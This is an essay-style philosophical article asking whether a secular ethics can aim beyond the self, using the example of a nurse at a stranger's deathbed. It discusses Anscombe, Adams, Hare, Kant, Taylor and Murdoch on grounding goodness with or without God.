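# Moral character without religious grounding: can a secular ethics reach beyond the self?

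## What makes an ethics self-referential or self-transcending

Secular ethics is any account of right and wrong that does not appeal to God, revelation or an afterlife. Religious people can hold one too, and many churchgoers give entirely secular reasons for keeping a promise. The opposing view is that morality needs religious grounding, meaning that it depends on God or a sacred order for its truth, its authority over us, our knowledge of it, or our motive to follow it. People who hold this view often add that someone with no God to answer to is answerable only to herself, so her ethics, however decent, ends up serving or echoing her own wishes.

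As that charge uses the terms, an ethics is self-referential when the agent's own desires, judgments or virtue are its aim or final standard. It is self-transcending when she aims at, and answers to, something whose worth does not depend on her wanting or approving it. These terms work badly for classifying whole moralities, because the self can come into a morality at several points.

### A nurse and a stranger

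A nurse is finishing a night shift. A man who came in by ambulance two days ago is dying, with no visitors and no known family. She could go home at seven, but she sits with him and holds his hand until he dies a little before nine. She tells no one, and nobody will ask her about it.

Similar cases are fairly common. In focus groups with 22 Norwegian healthcare workers for *Ensuring a good death* (Eriksen, Rokstad and colleagues, 2026), a nursing-home nurse said of patients without relatives, "We choose to be there because we don't want them to die alone." *Nurses' experiences of accompanying patients dying during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that some nurses stayed with dying old people after their shifts had ended. Both studies rely on what staff told interviewers, so they are better evidence of how nurses understand this work than of why they do it.

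There are four separate things to ask about the nurse in the chair:

1. What moves her to stay? This is her motive. It could be pity, habit, dread of feeling guilty on the bus home, or the thought that God is watching.
2. Whose good is she after? This is the object she cares about. Presumably it is the man, but she might care mainly about being the kind of nurse who stays.
3. How does she tell that staying is right? This is her standard of judgment.
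4. Why does that standard bind her? This is the ground of its authority.

Real motives are mixed. *End of life care during the COVID-19 pandemic* sums up how nurses and nurse assistants described care of the dying as "love and duty". One participant also spoke of letting relatives know afterwards that the patient had not died alone. The invented nurse has nobody to tell, so she can't be acting for credit, though she may still want to think well of herself.

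Motive and object are closely related, and they more or less merge if the nurse cares about the man's comfort purely as a way of avoiding guilt. But they can differ. Guilt might get her to sit with him, and ten minutes later she may be attending only to his breathing. A rough test for the object is what she would count as success. The Norwegian staff tried to have somebody with every dying patient unless the patient had asked to be alone. A nurse who leaves at a patient's request can still have got what she wanted if she cares about the patient, but not if she cares about having stayed.

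A standard is also distinct from its ground, the reason it binds someone. "Nobody should die alone" came up in all of the Norwegian focus groups. That standard does not mention the nurse, and she can fall short of it or misjudge whether it applies to this man. If a colleague thinks staying is right whenever it feels right to her, her standard does refer to herself, and she can hardly be mistaken as long as she consults her feelings honestly. "Nobody should die alone" may bind the nurse because God commands it, because a dying person's loneliness matters regardless of who notices, or because she has made the principle her own and could not respect herself if she dropped it. In the last case, the ground refers to her, but the standard is still about the dying man.

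A morality can be self-referential in one respect and not in another. A nurse who believes that God commands care for the dying, but who stays with a dying man because she fears hell, has a standard grounded outside herself and a motive concerned with her own safety. Roughly the reverse is true of her atheist colleague, who thinks moral standards arise from human commitments and stays out of concern for the man. Richard Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, describes rational egoism as the view that a person has reason to pursue only what is good for herself. Someone could hold that view as an objective truth that nobody invented, in which case its object would be the self but its ground would lie outside the self.

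All of these questions apply to religious morality too. A believer may keep the commandments out of gratitude or to get into heaven. She may seek her neighbour's good or her own salvation. She judges by scripture or the teaching of her church, but someone has to decide which passage applies to a man on a ventilator, and it may be her. She can also ask why God's commands bind her. Her answer may rest on God's goodness, which lies outside her, or on her own interest in avoiding punishment.

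### Being good and explaining goodness

Whether an unbeliever can be a good person is a different question from whether anybody could explain goodness, and its hold on us, if there were no God. Many people answer no to the first question. The political scientist Mark Alan Smith cites a survey in which nearly half of Americans said belief in God was necessary for being moral. Smith points out that Christian apologists, who defend the faith by argument, are usually more generous to unbelievers.

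William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, is one of them. In Reasonable Faith's *The Indispensability of Theological Meta Ethical Foundations for Morality*, he calls it arrogant and ignorant to claim that people cannot be good without believing in God, and he grants that unbelievers' lives sometimes put those of Christians to shame. He asks whether the values people live by are conventions, like driving on the left, or tastes, like a liking for certain foods, or whether they hold independently of our recognizing them. He thinks values that are objective in this sense require God. If the nurse is an atheist, Craig can still accept that she acted well, but he denies that atheism can explain why staying was good rather than just customary or to her liking.

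Thomas Smythe and Michael Rectenwald reply that Craig has given no good reason to think objective values are impossible without God, and that values objective in Craig's own sense exist even if God does not. Both sides agree that values are objective, but they disagree about what grounds them.

Keeping the questions separate prevents some bad arguments on both sides. The existence of kind atheists does not refute Craig. If God grounds morality, God grounds it for atheists too, and they can act well while being wrong about its ground, just as a person can do arithmetic correctly with a mistaken theory of what numbers are. Likewise, a proof that morality needs God would not show that unbelievers behave worse. Some unbelievers even accept that morality needs a religious grounding and conclude that nothing is really right or wrong.

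The separation holds fully only for claims about truth and authority, though. Someone who says that people need God to know what is right, or to care enough to do it, is making a claim about what unbelievers are like, so evidence about unbelievers bears on it directly.

### Mine without being about me

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher and Roman Catholic, argued that the values a person chooses for herself need not be about herself. Some of the suspicion of secular ethics rests on the assumption that they must be, since modern people decide for themselves what to believe and how to live. Taylor's book concerns authenticity, the ideal of being true to oneself and finding one's own way to live.

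Taylor distinguishes the manner in which a person comes to hold an end from its matter, which is what the end is about. Taylor concedes that the manner is self-referential in modern life. People now have to choose what tradition, law or nature once settled for them, and an authentic orientation has to be one's own. But if a person must hold an end as their own, it does not follow that the end must express or fulfil that person's desires. Taylor's examples of ends beyond the self are God, a political cause and tending the earth, and an atheist could hold the last two. The religious convert and the environmental campaigner each personally take up an end that is about something other than themselves.

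His longest illustration comes from poetry. A reader could learn what an angel was from medieval theologians' treatises on the ranks of cherubim and seraphim. The angels in Rainer Maria Rilke's *Duino Elegies* appear in no treatise, so a reader can understand them only through Rilke's own images and sensibility. This makes Rilke's manner thoroughly personal, but he writes about things other than himself. In "The Panther", for example, he tries to render the animal as if from inside it.

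Taylor calls the confusion of manner with matter "catastrophic". If people think their ends must be about themselves because those ends must be their own, self-absorption starts to look like the only honest way to live, and the worst kinds of subjectivism gain undeserved respectability. Taylor finds this confusion both among enthusiasts for self-fulfilment, who welcome the result, and among critics who long for the old public orders and dismiss any personally held vision as mere subjectivism. A religious critic who sees that secular people choose their own values, and infers from this alone that they worship themselves, is making the same error.

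Moran reaches a similar conclusion by examining ordinary desire, and he locates the error more precisely. When someone helps a stranger across the street, the egoist observes that the helper got what she wanted and concludes that she did it for her own satisfaction. Moran replies that "satisfaction" has two senses. A desire is satisfied when the thing desired comes about, whereas a person is satisfied when she feels pleased. One often happens without the other, as when people win fame and find it empty, or work for things they do not expect to live to see. "She got what she wanted" is true of every successful action, so we cannot learn from it what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about psychological egoism, the theory that people always pursue their own interest. If "self-interest" just means satisfying any preference one has, the theory becomes trivially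 true, but its defenders wanted a theory that observation could in principle refute. Moran takes his diagnosis from Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop who complained in the 1720s about calling every affection self-love merely because it is somebody's own.

None of this proves that the nurse was unselfish, since she may have been soothing her own distress. Moran acknowledges that the result so far is negative: the egoist has failed to show that the nurse must have been acting for her own sake.

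### Where the worth of an end comes from

An end can lie beyond the self and still be terrible. Taylor mentions that a cult of violence was among the roots of fascism, and a fascist militant may have given up comfort, family and finally his life for something larger than himself. Taylor's list includes "a political cause", but not every cause deserves that devotion, and the distinction between manner and matter does not help us tell which ones do.

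Taylor holds that people find genuine fulfilment only in ends with a significance independent of them and their desires, a much stronger claim than that such ends are possible. He supports it with an argument about what he calls horizons of significance, the backgrounds of importance against which a choice can matter at all. Jared Henderson, in *Horizons of Significance*, a commentary on the book, objects that he wanted to know how a horizon becomes significant. The complaint is fair, and Taylor says little about this. In a later instalment, *The struggle continues*, Henderson reports that readers had praised Taylor for assuming so little about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. He suggests that Taylor's own metaethical commitments begin to show by the end of the chapter on poetry.

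"Independent of us" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the worth of an end does not depend on what any one person wants, or that it does not depend on what all human beings want. A secular thinker could accept the first, weaker claim and reject the second. Somebody who cleans up a river for the sake of the towns downstream has an end beyond herself, but not beyond humanity. Taylor notices that people usually argue for protecting nature in this way, by pointing to human welfare. He thinks this argument is sound but incomplete, because wild places seem to make a claim on us in their own right.

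Some religious thinkers also place the worth of an end at least partly in the person. In *The Ontogenetic Ground of Value* (1978), Walter Conn argues that the ideal of authenticity needs a criterion. He uses the Jesuit philosopher Bernard Lonergan's criterion of self-transcendence, which people achieve when they understand something correctly, decide responsibly or love genuinely. Conn says that value is always value for a valuing person, but he denies that this makes it arbitrary, since the person's valuing has to meet the criterion. He compares this to truth, where a judgment happens in somebody's mind, at a certain time and after a certain education, but what it gets right goes beyond that mind.

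The main positions on where such worth comes from differ in what they would say about the dying man, and about why his loneliness mattered:

- Theists who accept religious grounding trace it to God. Divine command theorists are the most specific: in the formula given in *Can We Have Ethics without Religion?*, an act is obligatory if and only if God has commanded it. Others speak of a good beyond all particular goods and preferences, which *The Transcendent Character of the Good* likens to the pole of a compass.
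- Secular moral realists, Smythe and Rectenwald among them, hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels, so his loneliness would have mattered even if nobody had cared.
- Constructivists hold that moral truths follow from the standpoint of agents who value things, and do not exist apart from it. The nurse's reason to stay would come from what she is committed to in valuing anything at all.
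- Subjectivists and relativists hold that it mattered because she, or her community, minds about such things.
- Error theorists hold that it did not matter in the sense people intend, because nothing does.

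## The religious case that moral goodness needs a source beyond the human

Theists who say that the dying man's loneliness mattered because of God can mean several things. Some argue that without God nothing would oblige the nurse to stay, and others that nothing would make staying good. Still others worry that morality requires more of her than anyone can manage unaided, or that concern for strangers fades unless a love from outside the human world sustains it. Evidence about how unbelievers live bears only on these last two claims.

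### Obligation without a lawgiver

The argument about obligation comes from the English Catholic philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), though her own conclusion differs from the one religious writers often draw from it. In everyday use, she says, "ought" has to do with what is good or bad for something. Machinery ought to have oil, for example, because it runs badly without it. Modern philosophers also give the word a special moral sense, in which it seems to imply an absolute verdict on an action, like one of guilty. Aristotle could call a man unjust or a scoundrel, but he had no blanket term meaning "wrong" or "illicit". Anscombe thinks the blanket term came in with Christianity, which took its ethics from the Torah and taught for centuries that God's law requires whatever the virtues require. Later philosophers kept the word but gave up the idea of a divine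 lawgiver, and she compares them to people who still use the notion "criminal" after abolishing and forgetting their criminal courts.

As a set of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To say that someone morally ought to do something is to deliver a verdict that holds whatever she happens to want.
2. A verdict needs a law, and a law needs a legislator with authority over the people under it.
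3. No human legislator, and nothing in nature, can supply a law of this kind.
4. Without God, then, the moral "ought" keeps its emotional force but no longer means anything.

Anscombe supports the third premise by examining possible sources of moral law. A society's norms can be vile. If we took our laws from nature, we might conclude that we should eat the weaker. A contract binds only people who knew they were entering one. She calls Kant's idea that we legislate for ourselves absurd, because legislating requires superior power. Human virtues might provide a norm, just as a full set of teeth is the norm for the species, but that kind of norm is no longer a law.

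Anscombe advises dropping "morally wrong" and saying "unjust" or "untruthful" instead. She strongly believed in divine law, as Biola University's *Elizabeth Anscombe* points out, but in the paper she says that unbelievers can do ethics as Aristotle did, rather than urging them to return to God. On her view, an atheist who thinks it would be callous to leave the man alone makes sense, and may care about it as much as anyone. He lacks only an account of what "and you are obliged not to" adds to "that would be callous". Her argument is therefore a fairly narrow one about explanation.

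*Is Divine Law Indispensable to Moral Obligation?* (Lowder 2025) sets out Anscombe's reasoning step by step and raises eight objections. The most damaging is that she argues by elimination but leaves out some of the alternatives. One is the view that the badness of a baby's torture obliges anyone who could easily stop it. Others are later contract theories, such as those of John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, which appeal to principles that people would choose under fair conditions, or could not reasonably reject, rather than to an actual agreement. Anscombe could reply that none of these is a *law*, but her argument would then depend on the second premise, and it is not obvious that obligation has to be law-like. Someone who promises to return a book seems to owe it without any legislation. Similarly, in an example from Anscombe's own paper, a customer owes a grocer money after he has delivered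 the potatoes and sent the bill, and in normal circumstances that follows from the facts and the institutions around them.

Some of Lowder's other objections are weaker. He argues that if we morally ought to obey God, deriving that obligation from God's command is circular. Anscombe anticipated this objection. Asking for a further moral "ought" behind divine law assumes that obligation exists outside law, which she denies. Lowder also says that her view makes murder wrong solely because God forbids it. But Anscombe holds that punishing a man for what he is known not to have done is unjust in any circumstances, and that God's law adds an obligation to refrain from what is already unjust.

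Lowder has a better argument about the requirement that a law be made known to the people under it. Anscombe accepts this requirement and reports the old answer that every adult learns God's law through the knowledge of good and evil. Lowder objects that reasonable unbelievers may know what is right without knowing that anyone has commanded it, just as a driver can slow down for a dangerous bend without knowing that there is a speed limit.

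Friedrich Nietzsche, a critic of Christianity, agreed that its morality depends on belief in God. In *Twilight of the Idols* (1888), he mocks the English, and the novelist George Eliot in particular, for giving up the Christian God but holding even more firmly to Christian morality. Eliot had translated two famous critical books on Christianity into English. Nietzsche argues that Christianity is a connected whole. It teaches that only God knows what is good and evil for human beings, so its morality is a command beyond all criticism and "stands and falls with faith in God". He thinks the English feel that they know right from wrong by intuition because Christian judgments have dominated them for so long that they have forgotten where those judgments came from.

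Nietzsche's claim goes further than Anscombe's. She thought that "unjust" would survive the loss of God, whereas he thought that unbelievers lose their right to the whole of Christian morality. He did not regret that loss, since he also held that there are no moral facts.

Nietzsche's description fits only some Christians, though. The natural-law thinkers Anscombe mentions held that every adult knows good and evil, and a morality that people can know in this way need not collapse when they stop believing in its author. The origin of a belief also doesn't settle what supports it now; chemists, for example, learned a good deal from alchemists. Still, Nietzsche is right that a person who has dropped the theology but kept the love of neighbour owes some reason for keeping it, and "everyone knows that" is a poor reason if everyone was brought up on the theology.

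### God as the standard of goodness

Robert Merrihew Adams, an American philosopher, built the most developed modern theory of this kind in his book *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He starts from goodness and brings in law and obligation later. His subject is what he calls excellence, the goodness of whatever deserves love or admiration, as opposed to mere usefulness. Adams (2002), in *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, summarizes the theory, and its core comes to this:

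1. When people call something good, they generally mean to state a fact that does not depend on anyone's preferences, feelings or beliefs.
2. The meaning of "good" settles what role the property of goodness has to play, but not which property plays it.
3. The excellence we meet in the world seems to point to a standard beyond itself.
4. Resembling God plays the role better than any rival property does, at least if there is a God.
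5. So the excellence of finite things consists in their resembling God.

The second premise is based on Hilary Putnam's work on words like "water". People used that word competently for thousands of years before anyone knew that water was H2O. In the same way, Adams thinks, an atheist can use "good" competently, and be right about which things are good, without knowing what goodness is. The nurse's patience would be good because it faintly resembles God's love, whether or not she ever thinks about God.

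An unbeliever will reject the fourth premise. According to a review on the Internet Infidels site, Adams avoids direct arguments for God's existence and hopes that his theory will support theism indirectly, by making sense of ethics. How strongly it supports theism depends on whether the theory is coherent, and a very old question suggests that it might not be.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is on his way to prosecute his own father for letting a labourer die. Euthyphro is sure this is pious, and eventually says that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Later philosophers have asked the same question about one God and goodness in general, and both answers look like a problem for anyone who thinks goodness comes from God.

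If God loves kindness because it is good, then kindness is good whether or not God loves it. God may be a better judge of kindness than we are, and the best possible teacher of it, but God is still consulting a standard that an atheist can appeal to as well.

If kindness is instead good because God loves it, then cruelty would have been good if God had loved it. The badness of cruelty would depend on God's attitude to it, so it couldn't be the reason God would never love cruelty. Leibniz, a devout theist, raised a further problem by asking why anyone should praise God for what he has done if he would have been equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite.

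Critics can ask Adams in particular whether love is good because God is loving, or whether God deserves to be the standard because God is loving.

Adams replies by separating goodness from obligation. Goodness lies in what God is like, which God did not choose, rather than in anything God decides or commands. Commands matter only for obligation. If an act is obligatory, and not merely good or even best, one *has to* do it, and remorse and other people's anger are fitting if one doesn't. Adams thinks this force comes from relationships, in which people make demands on one another. A member of an orchestra has to turn up for the concert because the others are relying on her. But human demands are often bad, so he concludes that moral obligation consists in the commands of a supremely good and loving God. On this view, the nurse's decision to stay until nine, when her shift ended at seven, could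 be excellent without being obligatory.

The division lets Adams avoid the crude form of both answers. God's commands are not arbitrary, because they express a loving nature. A command to be cruel for its own sake would not come from a loving God, so it would not bind anyone. God also does not consult a separate standard.

It is less clear how much a loving nature rules out. *Adams on the nature of obligation* objects that it rules out horrific commands only if God's love is unlike the jealous, strongly preferential sort. The obvious test is the command to Abraham to sacrifice his son, which Adams discusses in *Responses* (2002), a set of replies to his critics. He argues that it would be unreasonable to believe that such a command came from God, and that believers can judge such things humanely only if they already have a reasonably sound sense of the good. He admits that his theory seems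 to imply that we would have to obey if a loving God did command it, and thinks it wisest not to decide in advance what one would do.

In practice, then, a believer has to use her sense of the good to check what passes for revelation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum suspected from this that the transcendent Good plays a smaller role in the theory than Adams supposed. Adams answers that its main purpose was never to help people find out what is good. People of all faiths and none learn to make moral judgments through shared practices, and the theory is about what those judgments track. His argument, like Anscombe's, is therefore about explanation, and does not suggest that the atheist at the bedside sees less or cares less.

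Another worry is that this view leaves "God is good" with too little meaning. If to be good is to resemble God, the sentence seems to mean only that God resembles God, just as everything resembles itself.

Adams partly answers this by distinguishing the meaning of a word from the nature of the thing it names. "Water is H2O" is informative, even though water could not have been anything else. Likewise, to say "God is good" is to claim that God fills the role of the being most worthy of love and admiration, and a person could understand that claim and deny it. Lowder makes a related complaint that a God without duties cannot be morally perfect in any meaningful sense. That counts against people who think perfection means doing one's duty, but Adams doesn't hold that view.

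The rest of the worry is harder to answer. A believer asked why God fills the role will probably mention love, justice and faithfulness. If those are what make God worthy of admiration, they seem to be the standard, and Socrates' question arises again. William Alston, who defended a view close to Adams's, accepted that explanation has to stop somewhere and thought it could stop at God. He compared God to the metal bar in Paris that once defined the metre, which was a metre long without having to match any further standard. The comparison is flawed, because any other bar would have served as well, and no believer thinks that of God. But a secular philosopher has to stop somewhere too, perhaps at the claim that kindness is simply good. The dilemma therefore defeats the view that God's *will* makes things good, but against Adams it shows only that he needs a reason to prefer his stopping place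 to the atheist's.

Susan Wolf, another of Adams's critics, found it "totally baffling" that good things should literally resemble God, and Adams conceded that it is not easy to see how a good meal does. He suggested that a meal and a fine performance of the Brandenburg Concertos have some kinship in excellence, even if it is hard to say what they share. Some likenesses to God are also plainly not good, such as a tyrant's likeness to God in being powerful. *Adams' theory of goodness as Godlikeness amended* (2023) notes that Adams never thought just any resemblance was enough. In his book, Adams requires the likeness to be of a kind that could give God a reason to love the thing. But the natural explanation of why it would be a reason is that the thing is good, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

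Another argument in this family concerns how we could know about objective goodness. Angus Ritchie, in *From Goodness to God* (2012), assumes that moral truths exist independently of human opinion and that people have some fallible ability to discover them. He accepts evolution by natural selection, but argues that we have no reason to expect it to produce creatures whose moral reasoning tracks the truth unless it expresses the purposes of a loving creator. He does not take this to mean that only religious people can be good, have reason to be good, or know what is right. He even says that believers who do right only for an eternal reward are as selfish as anyone else, with different beliefs about the facts.

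The argument does not work against people who reject its first assumption, such as constructivists. Those who accept it can reply that natural selection gave humans general powers of reasoning, which they then applied to subjects that never helped anyone survive, such as the theory of prime numbers. Whether moral reasoning works this way is open to dispute, because moral judgment depends heavily on feelings that have their own evolutionary history. Ritchie has found a real puzzle for secular realists but has not proved that they cannot solve it.

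### Falling short of the demand

John Hare's book *The Moral Gap* (1996) is about failure. Hare, a Christian philosopher, argues as follows:

1. Morality demands that we give other people's interests the same weight as our own, and put duty before our own happiness when they conflict.
2. Human beings have a deep tendency to do the reverse, and cannot overcome it by their own efforts.
3. If people ought to do something, they must be able to do it.
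4. So unless morality is demanding the impossible, help must be available from outside.

Christians believe that God helps people meet the demands of morality. Hare thinks secular philosophers try to close the gap between those demands and human ability by exaggerating what people can do, lowering the demands until people can meet them, or finding a natural substitute for God's help. He argues that none of these works.

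The framework comes from Kant, who fits the religious case awkwardly because he held that the moral law comes from reason itself and that nobody needs the idea of God to recognize a duty or have a motive for doing it. God enters his argument through the goal of a moral life. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argued that reason requires us to pursue the highest good, a world in which people are virtuous and are happy in proportion to their virtue. This requires a will that conforms completely to the moral law, which no human being achieves at any moment of her life. We can only make endless progress towards it, so we must assume that we are immortal. The highest good also requires happiness to match virtue. Nothing in nature appears to ensure this, so we must assume a God who can. Kant called these assumptions postulates. He thought that a person committed to the highest good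 is entitled to believe what makes it possible, but that this belief does not amount to knowledge.

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant imagined a righteous man, like Spinoza, who is convinced that there is no God and no afterlife. The man wants nothing for himself and tries to do good. But he sees deceit and violence all around him, and other honest people suffering from poverty, illness and early death like the animals, until one wide grave takes them all. Kant thought that such a man would have to give up his goal as impossible or assume that God exists. Anscombe raises a related problem when she remarks that it is hard to believe Aristotle's good man is "flourishing" if he is hungry, friendless and in pain. The Jew or Christian, she says, need not work out how justice will profit him, because he leaves that to God.

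Both arguments rely on "ought implies can", and that principle probably supports less than either one needs. The nurse can stay tonight, and she could very likely do the right thing on any particular occasion, but she can't get through a whole life without ever failing. It is not clear that she has a duty to do that, rather than a duty to keep trying. Much the same is true of the highest good. A doctor can work against disease without supposing that anyone will abolish it, and a duty to promote justice doesn't obviously require that perfect justice will one day be achieved. The argument for immortality has a further difficulty, because endless progress never reaches its end. Kant answered that God, who is outside time, can see the whole series as complete.

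Hare could fairly say that "keep trying" makes light of how people fail, since most of us hardly attempt impartiality. But upbringing, friends and decent institutions change what people can do, and Hare has to show that they could never change it enough. He must also say who gets God's help. If only believers get it, their lives should show it. If unbelievers get it too, they have the strength they need even if they can't explain where it comes from.

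Hare's argument bears on motive more than Anscombe's or Adams's does, because the weakness he describes is a weakness of will. Kant's argument bears on motive less directly, since his righteous atheist already has a motive but risks losing heart.

### Loving people who disappoint

Charles Taylor's case is almost entirely about motive. In *A Secular Age* (2007) he uses the term "exclusive humanism" for an outlook that accepts no final goal or allegiance beyond human flourishing. He regards it as a remarkable achievement that large numbers of people came to believe, without reference to God, in universal benevolence, the duty to relieve suffering anywhere and for anyone. He thinks this belief drew on Christian love of neighbour, but unlike Nietzsche, he does not conclude that secular people have no right to it.

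Charles Taylor doubts how long secular humanists can live up to modern moral demands. Earlier societies would have found these demands extraordinary, such as sending money to earthquake victims on the other side of the world. Taylor believes that demands this high need a strong moral source, meaning something that moves a person to be good when she contemplates or loves it. His 1996 lecture "A Catholic Modernity?" considers what a humanist's source might be. It could be a sense of her own worth as a benevolent person, but that depends on fashion and on how she feels about herself. It could also be admiration for what human beings are capable of, but actual people are bound to let her down. They waste the money, resent the help, or behave as badly as the people who oppressed them. The higher her hopes were, the more easily they turn into contempt, and reformers who feel contempt for the people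 they are helping tend to start coercing them.

Taylor contrasts this with love for a person as made in the image of God, which does not depend on what the person has made of himself. He believes such love is possible, and admits that this belief rests on faith.

The psychology seems plausible, and twentieth-century revolutions supply plenty of examples. But it fits some kinds of humanism much better than others. Someone who helps people because she admires their potential can expect disappointment, while someone moved by their pain doesn't need them to be impressive. The dying man would be no less frightened if he had been lazy and unkind all his life. Religious benevolence can sour too, as Taylor knew, and missionaries and inquisitors have often coerced people for their own good. So the argument depends on a long-term comparison of how well believers and unbelievers go on caring about strangers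 who disappoint them, which can't be settled by reflecting on the idea of love.

Rowan Williams, a former Archbishop of Canterbury, made a related point about worth in a 2012 lecture on the person and the individual. He argued that everyone is in a relation to God before they are in any relation to other people or to society, so their worth doesn't depend on being rational, useful or wanted. The reasoning is strong as far as it goes. Most of the features that people cite to explain human dignity, such as reason or self-direction, come in degrees. Some human beings have very little of them, and a man close to death may have lost them altogether. If everyone has equal and unconditional worth, its basis has to be something that doesn't vary in this way, and God's love for each person would fit.

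Williams's argument is about what explains the man's worth, since the nurse can treat him as infinitely valuable without any theory of why he is. The argument is most effective against secular accounts that base worth on abilities. It is less effective against accounts that base worth on being human or on being able to suffer, though the first kind needs a reason why species matters and the second leaves out people in permanent comas.

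The appeal to God's love also faces a version of Socrates' question. If God loves a person because they are worth loving, they already had that worth. If God's love gives them their worth, then that worth depends on something outside them, so it is odd to call it unconditional, even if the love never fails.

Wolf made a similar objection to Adams. She said that we seem to owe some obligations directly to people, "independently of God's endorsement". If the nurse had promised the man that she would stay and then slipped away, the nurse would have wronged *him*. Adams agreed that we do owe things to one another and that his book had left something out here, but he still held that God's commands determine what people can rightly demand. He considered appealing instead to the best set of requirements that a society could adopt. He doubted that there is a single best set, and thought that a rule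 nobody has adopted has a weaker hold on people than a demand somebody actually makes. But he accepted that ethical theorists who do not believe in a divine commander may reasonably base right and wrong on how good or reasonable the requirements are, though the resulting obligations will be less definite.

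## Secular views on which goodness lies outside the self

Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) was a novelist who also taught philosophy at Oxford. She did not believe in God, but she agreed with the religious writers that people did not invent the demands of goodness and that most people are badly placed to meet them. Her best-known philosophical book, *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), collects three essays in which she looks for something that could do for an unbeliever what God does for a believer.

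### The self-concerned mind

Iris Murdoch starts close to where John Hare would later start with his moral gap. She takes from Freud a picture of the mind as "an egocentric system of quasi-mechanical energy", shaped by its own history and hard for its owner to understand or control. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God, Good, and the Limits of Science*, notes that she treats this as a secular version of original sin. She then asks whether there are techniques for redirecting this naturally selfish energy so that people can be sure of acting rightly when they have to choose. Prayer is one such technique for believers, and Murdoch wants a secular counterpart.

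Murdoch mainly uses "selfishness" to mean a kind of fantasy, in which people serve the "fat, relentless ego" by telling themselves consoling stories and casting others in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* points out that she pays much more attention to this than to people taking more than their share. The nurse who gives up two hours of sleep for a dying stranger could still be selfish in Murdoch's sense. She would be generous to him, but she might picture him as peaceful and grateful without noticing that he is angry and wants the window open.

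Murdoch's remedy is to look outwards. If she is right about the problem, resolving to choose better won't help much, because people can choose only within the world they see. Nor will studying one's own motives, since it keeps attention on the self. She borrows the word "attention" from Simone Weil, a French philosopher and Christian mystic, and uses it for "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". For Weil, the ultimate object of attention was God, and attending largely meant waiting. Murdoch dropped God and made the looking more active. When it works, it leads to what she calls unselfing, in which self-concern loosens because attention has gone to something real outside the self.

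In Murdoch's most famous example, she is looking out of her window, anxious and resentful, brooding over some damage to her prestige, when she notices a hovering kestrel. The brooding self disappears, and for a moment there is only the kestrel. When she thinks about the slight again, it seems less important. Her friend Mary Midgley explains, in a 1998 essay on the Lewisiana website, that we break out of self-preoccupation chiefly by directly perceiving things that are no part of us. Murdoch had not decided to think less about herself, and such a decision would probably have failed.

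### The mother-in-law and the daughter-in-law

A kestrel is an easy case because it is beautiful and wants nothing from anyone. Murdoch's other famous example is about a person. A woman, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, pert, brusque, sometimes positively rude and always tiresomely juvenile, but M has excellent manners and never lets this show. Murdoch then supposes that D has moved away or died, so M can no longer treat her well or badly.

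M could easily hold on to her grievance, but she is capable of self-criticism. She realises that she may be snobbish and narrow-minded, and that she is jealous. She decides to look again at the D she remembers, and her opinion gradually changes. D now seems refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and spontaneous rather than undignified. M's behaviour does not change, since it was already impeccable. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, stresses that M has no new information either; she is reconsidering the same remarks and manners.

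Murdoch aimed the example at two views common among philosophers of her time. On one view, people's thoughts and feelings matter morally only if they show in conduct. On the other, a word like "juvenile" joins a neutral description to the speaker's disapproval, so M could change her attitude to D but could not learn anything about her. Both views are wrong if, as most readers feel, M has done something good and now understands D better.

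The example also bears on whether a secular person can answer to anything beyond herself. If M's feelings had been her standard, her dislike of D would have settled the matter. Instead, she considered that the dislike might reveal something about herself, and she checked it against D. Her new approval doesn't make D spontaneous. Murdoch says that such a change could be self-deception, but stipulates that M's is not. Nobody commanded M to look again. A believer may suspect that grace prompted her, and the story can't rule that out, but nothing in the correction itself depends on it.

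The stipulation hides a difficulty, because in real life nobody would tell M which picture of D was true. Discovering that she was jealous gives M a reason to distrust her first opinion, but not yet a reason to adopt the kinder one, since a jealous woman can still be right that her daughter-in-law is rude. M might also favor the kinder picture because she wants to believe that her son chose well. She would have to ask whether it made better sense of what D actually did, including the awkward incidents, and whether people who knew D would recognize her in it. These checks are fallible, but they do test the kinder picture, because it could fail them.

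The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought the example showed rather little. M has got over her snobbery in one case, he said, but she has not come to see herself or her world differently. Jamieson replies that Murdoch's other writings suggest a larger change. In Murdoch's view, people deepen their grasp of words like "love" throughout their lives, and their idea of love at forty differs from the one they had at twenty. If M has a better idea of what spontaneity is, she will apply it to other people as well as to D.

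The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more serious problem. Murdoch traces bad vision to private fantasy and says very little about stereotypes, which people absorb without choosing them and often without noticing. Unlike her jealousy, M's snobbery came from her class. If everyone she knew would have called D common, she might never have thought to look again.

### Whether the Good borrows from God

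To revise her opinion of her daughter-in-law, the mother-in-law in Iris Murdoch's example needs only to look at her again and to think that her own opinion could be more just. Murdoch also believed in what she called the Good. She described God as "a single perfect transcendent non-representable and necessarily real object of attention", and proposed that moral philosophy should keep a concept with all these features but give up the idea that it is a person. She thought any being personal enough to count as God might not have existed, and so could not be necessary in the way goodness is. She also distrusted the comfort people find in God, because fantasy provides comfort. On her view, human life has no overall purpose, and the only genuine way to be good is to be good "for nothing".

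Iris Murdoch's later argument that the Good is real adapts one that Anselm, a medieval archbishop, gave for God's existence. As Mason and Dougherty reconstruct it in *Murdoch's Ontological Argument*, the argument begins with the fact that people notice degrees of goodness everywhere, even in how honestly they look at a blade of grass. These judgments rest on an idea of perfection that nobody can conceive of human life without, and from this Murdoch concludes that the Good exists.

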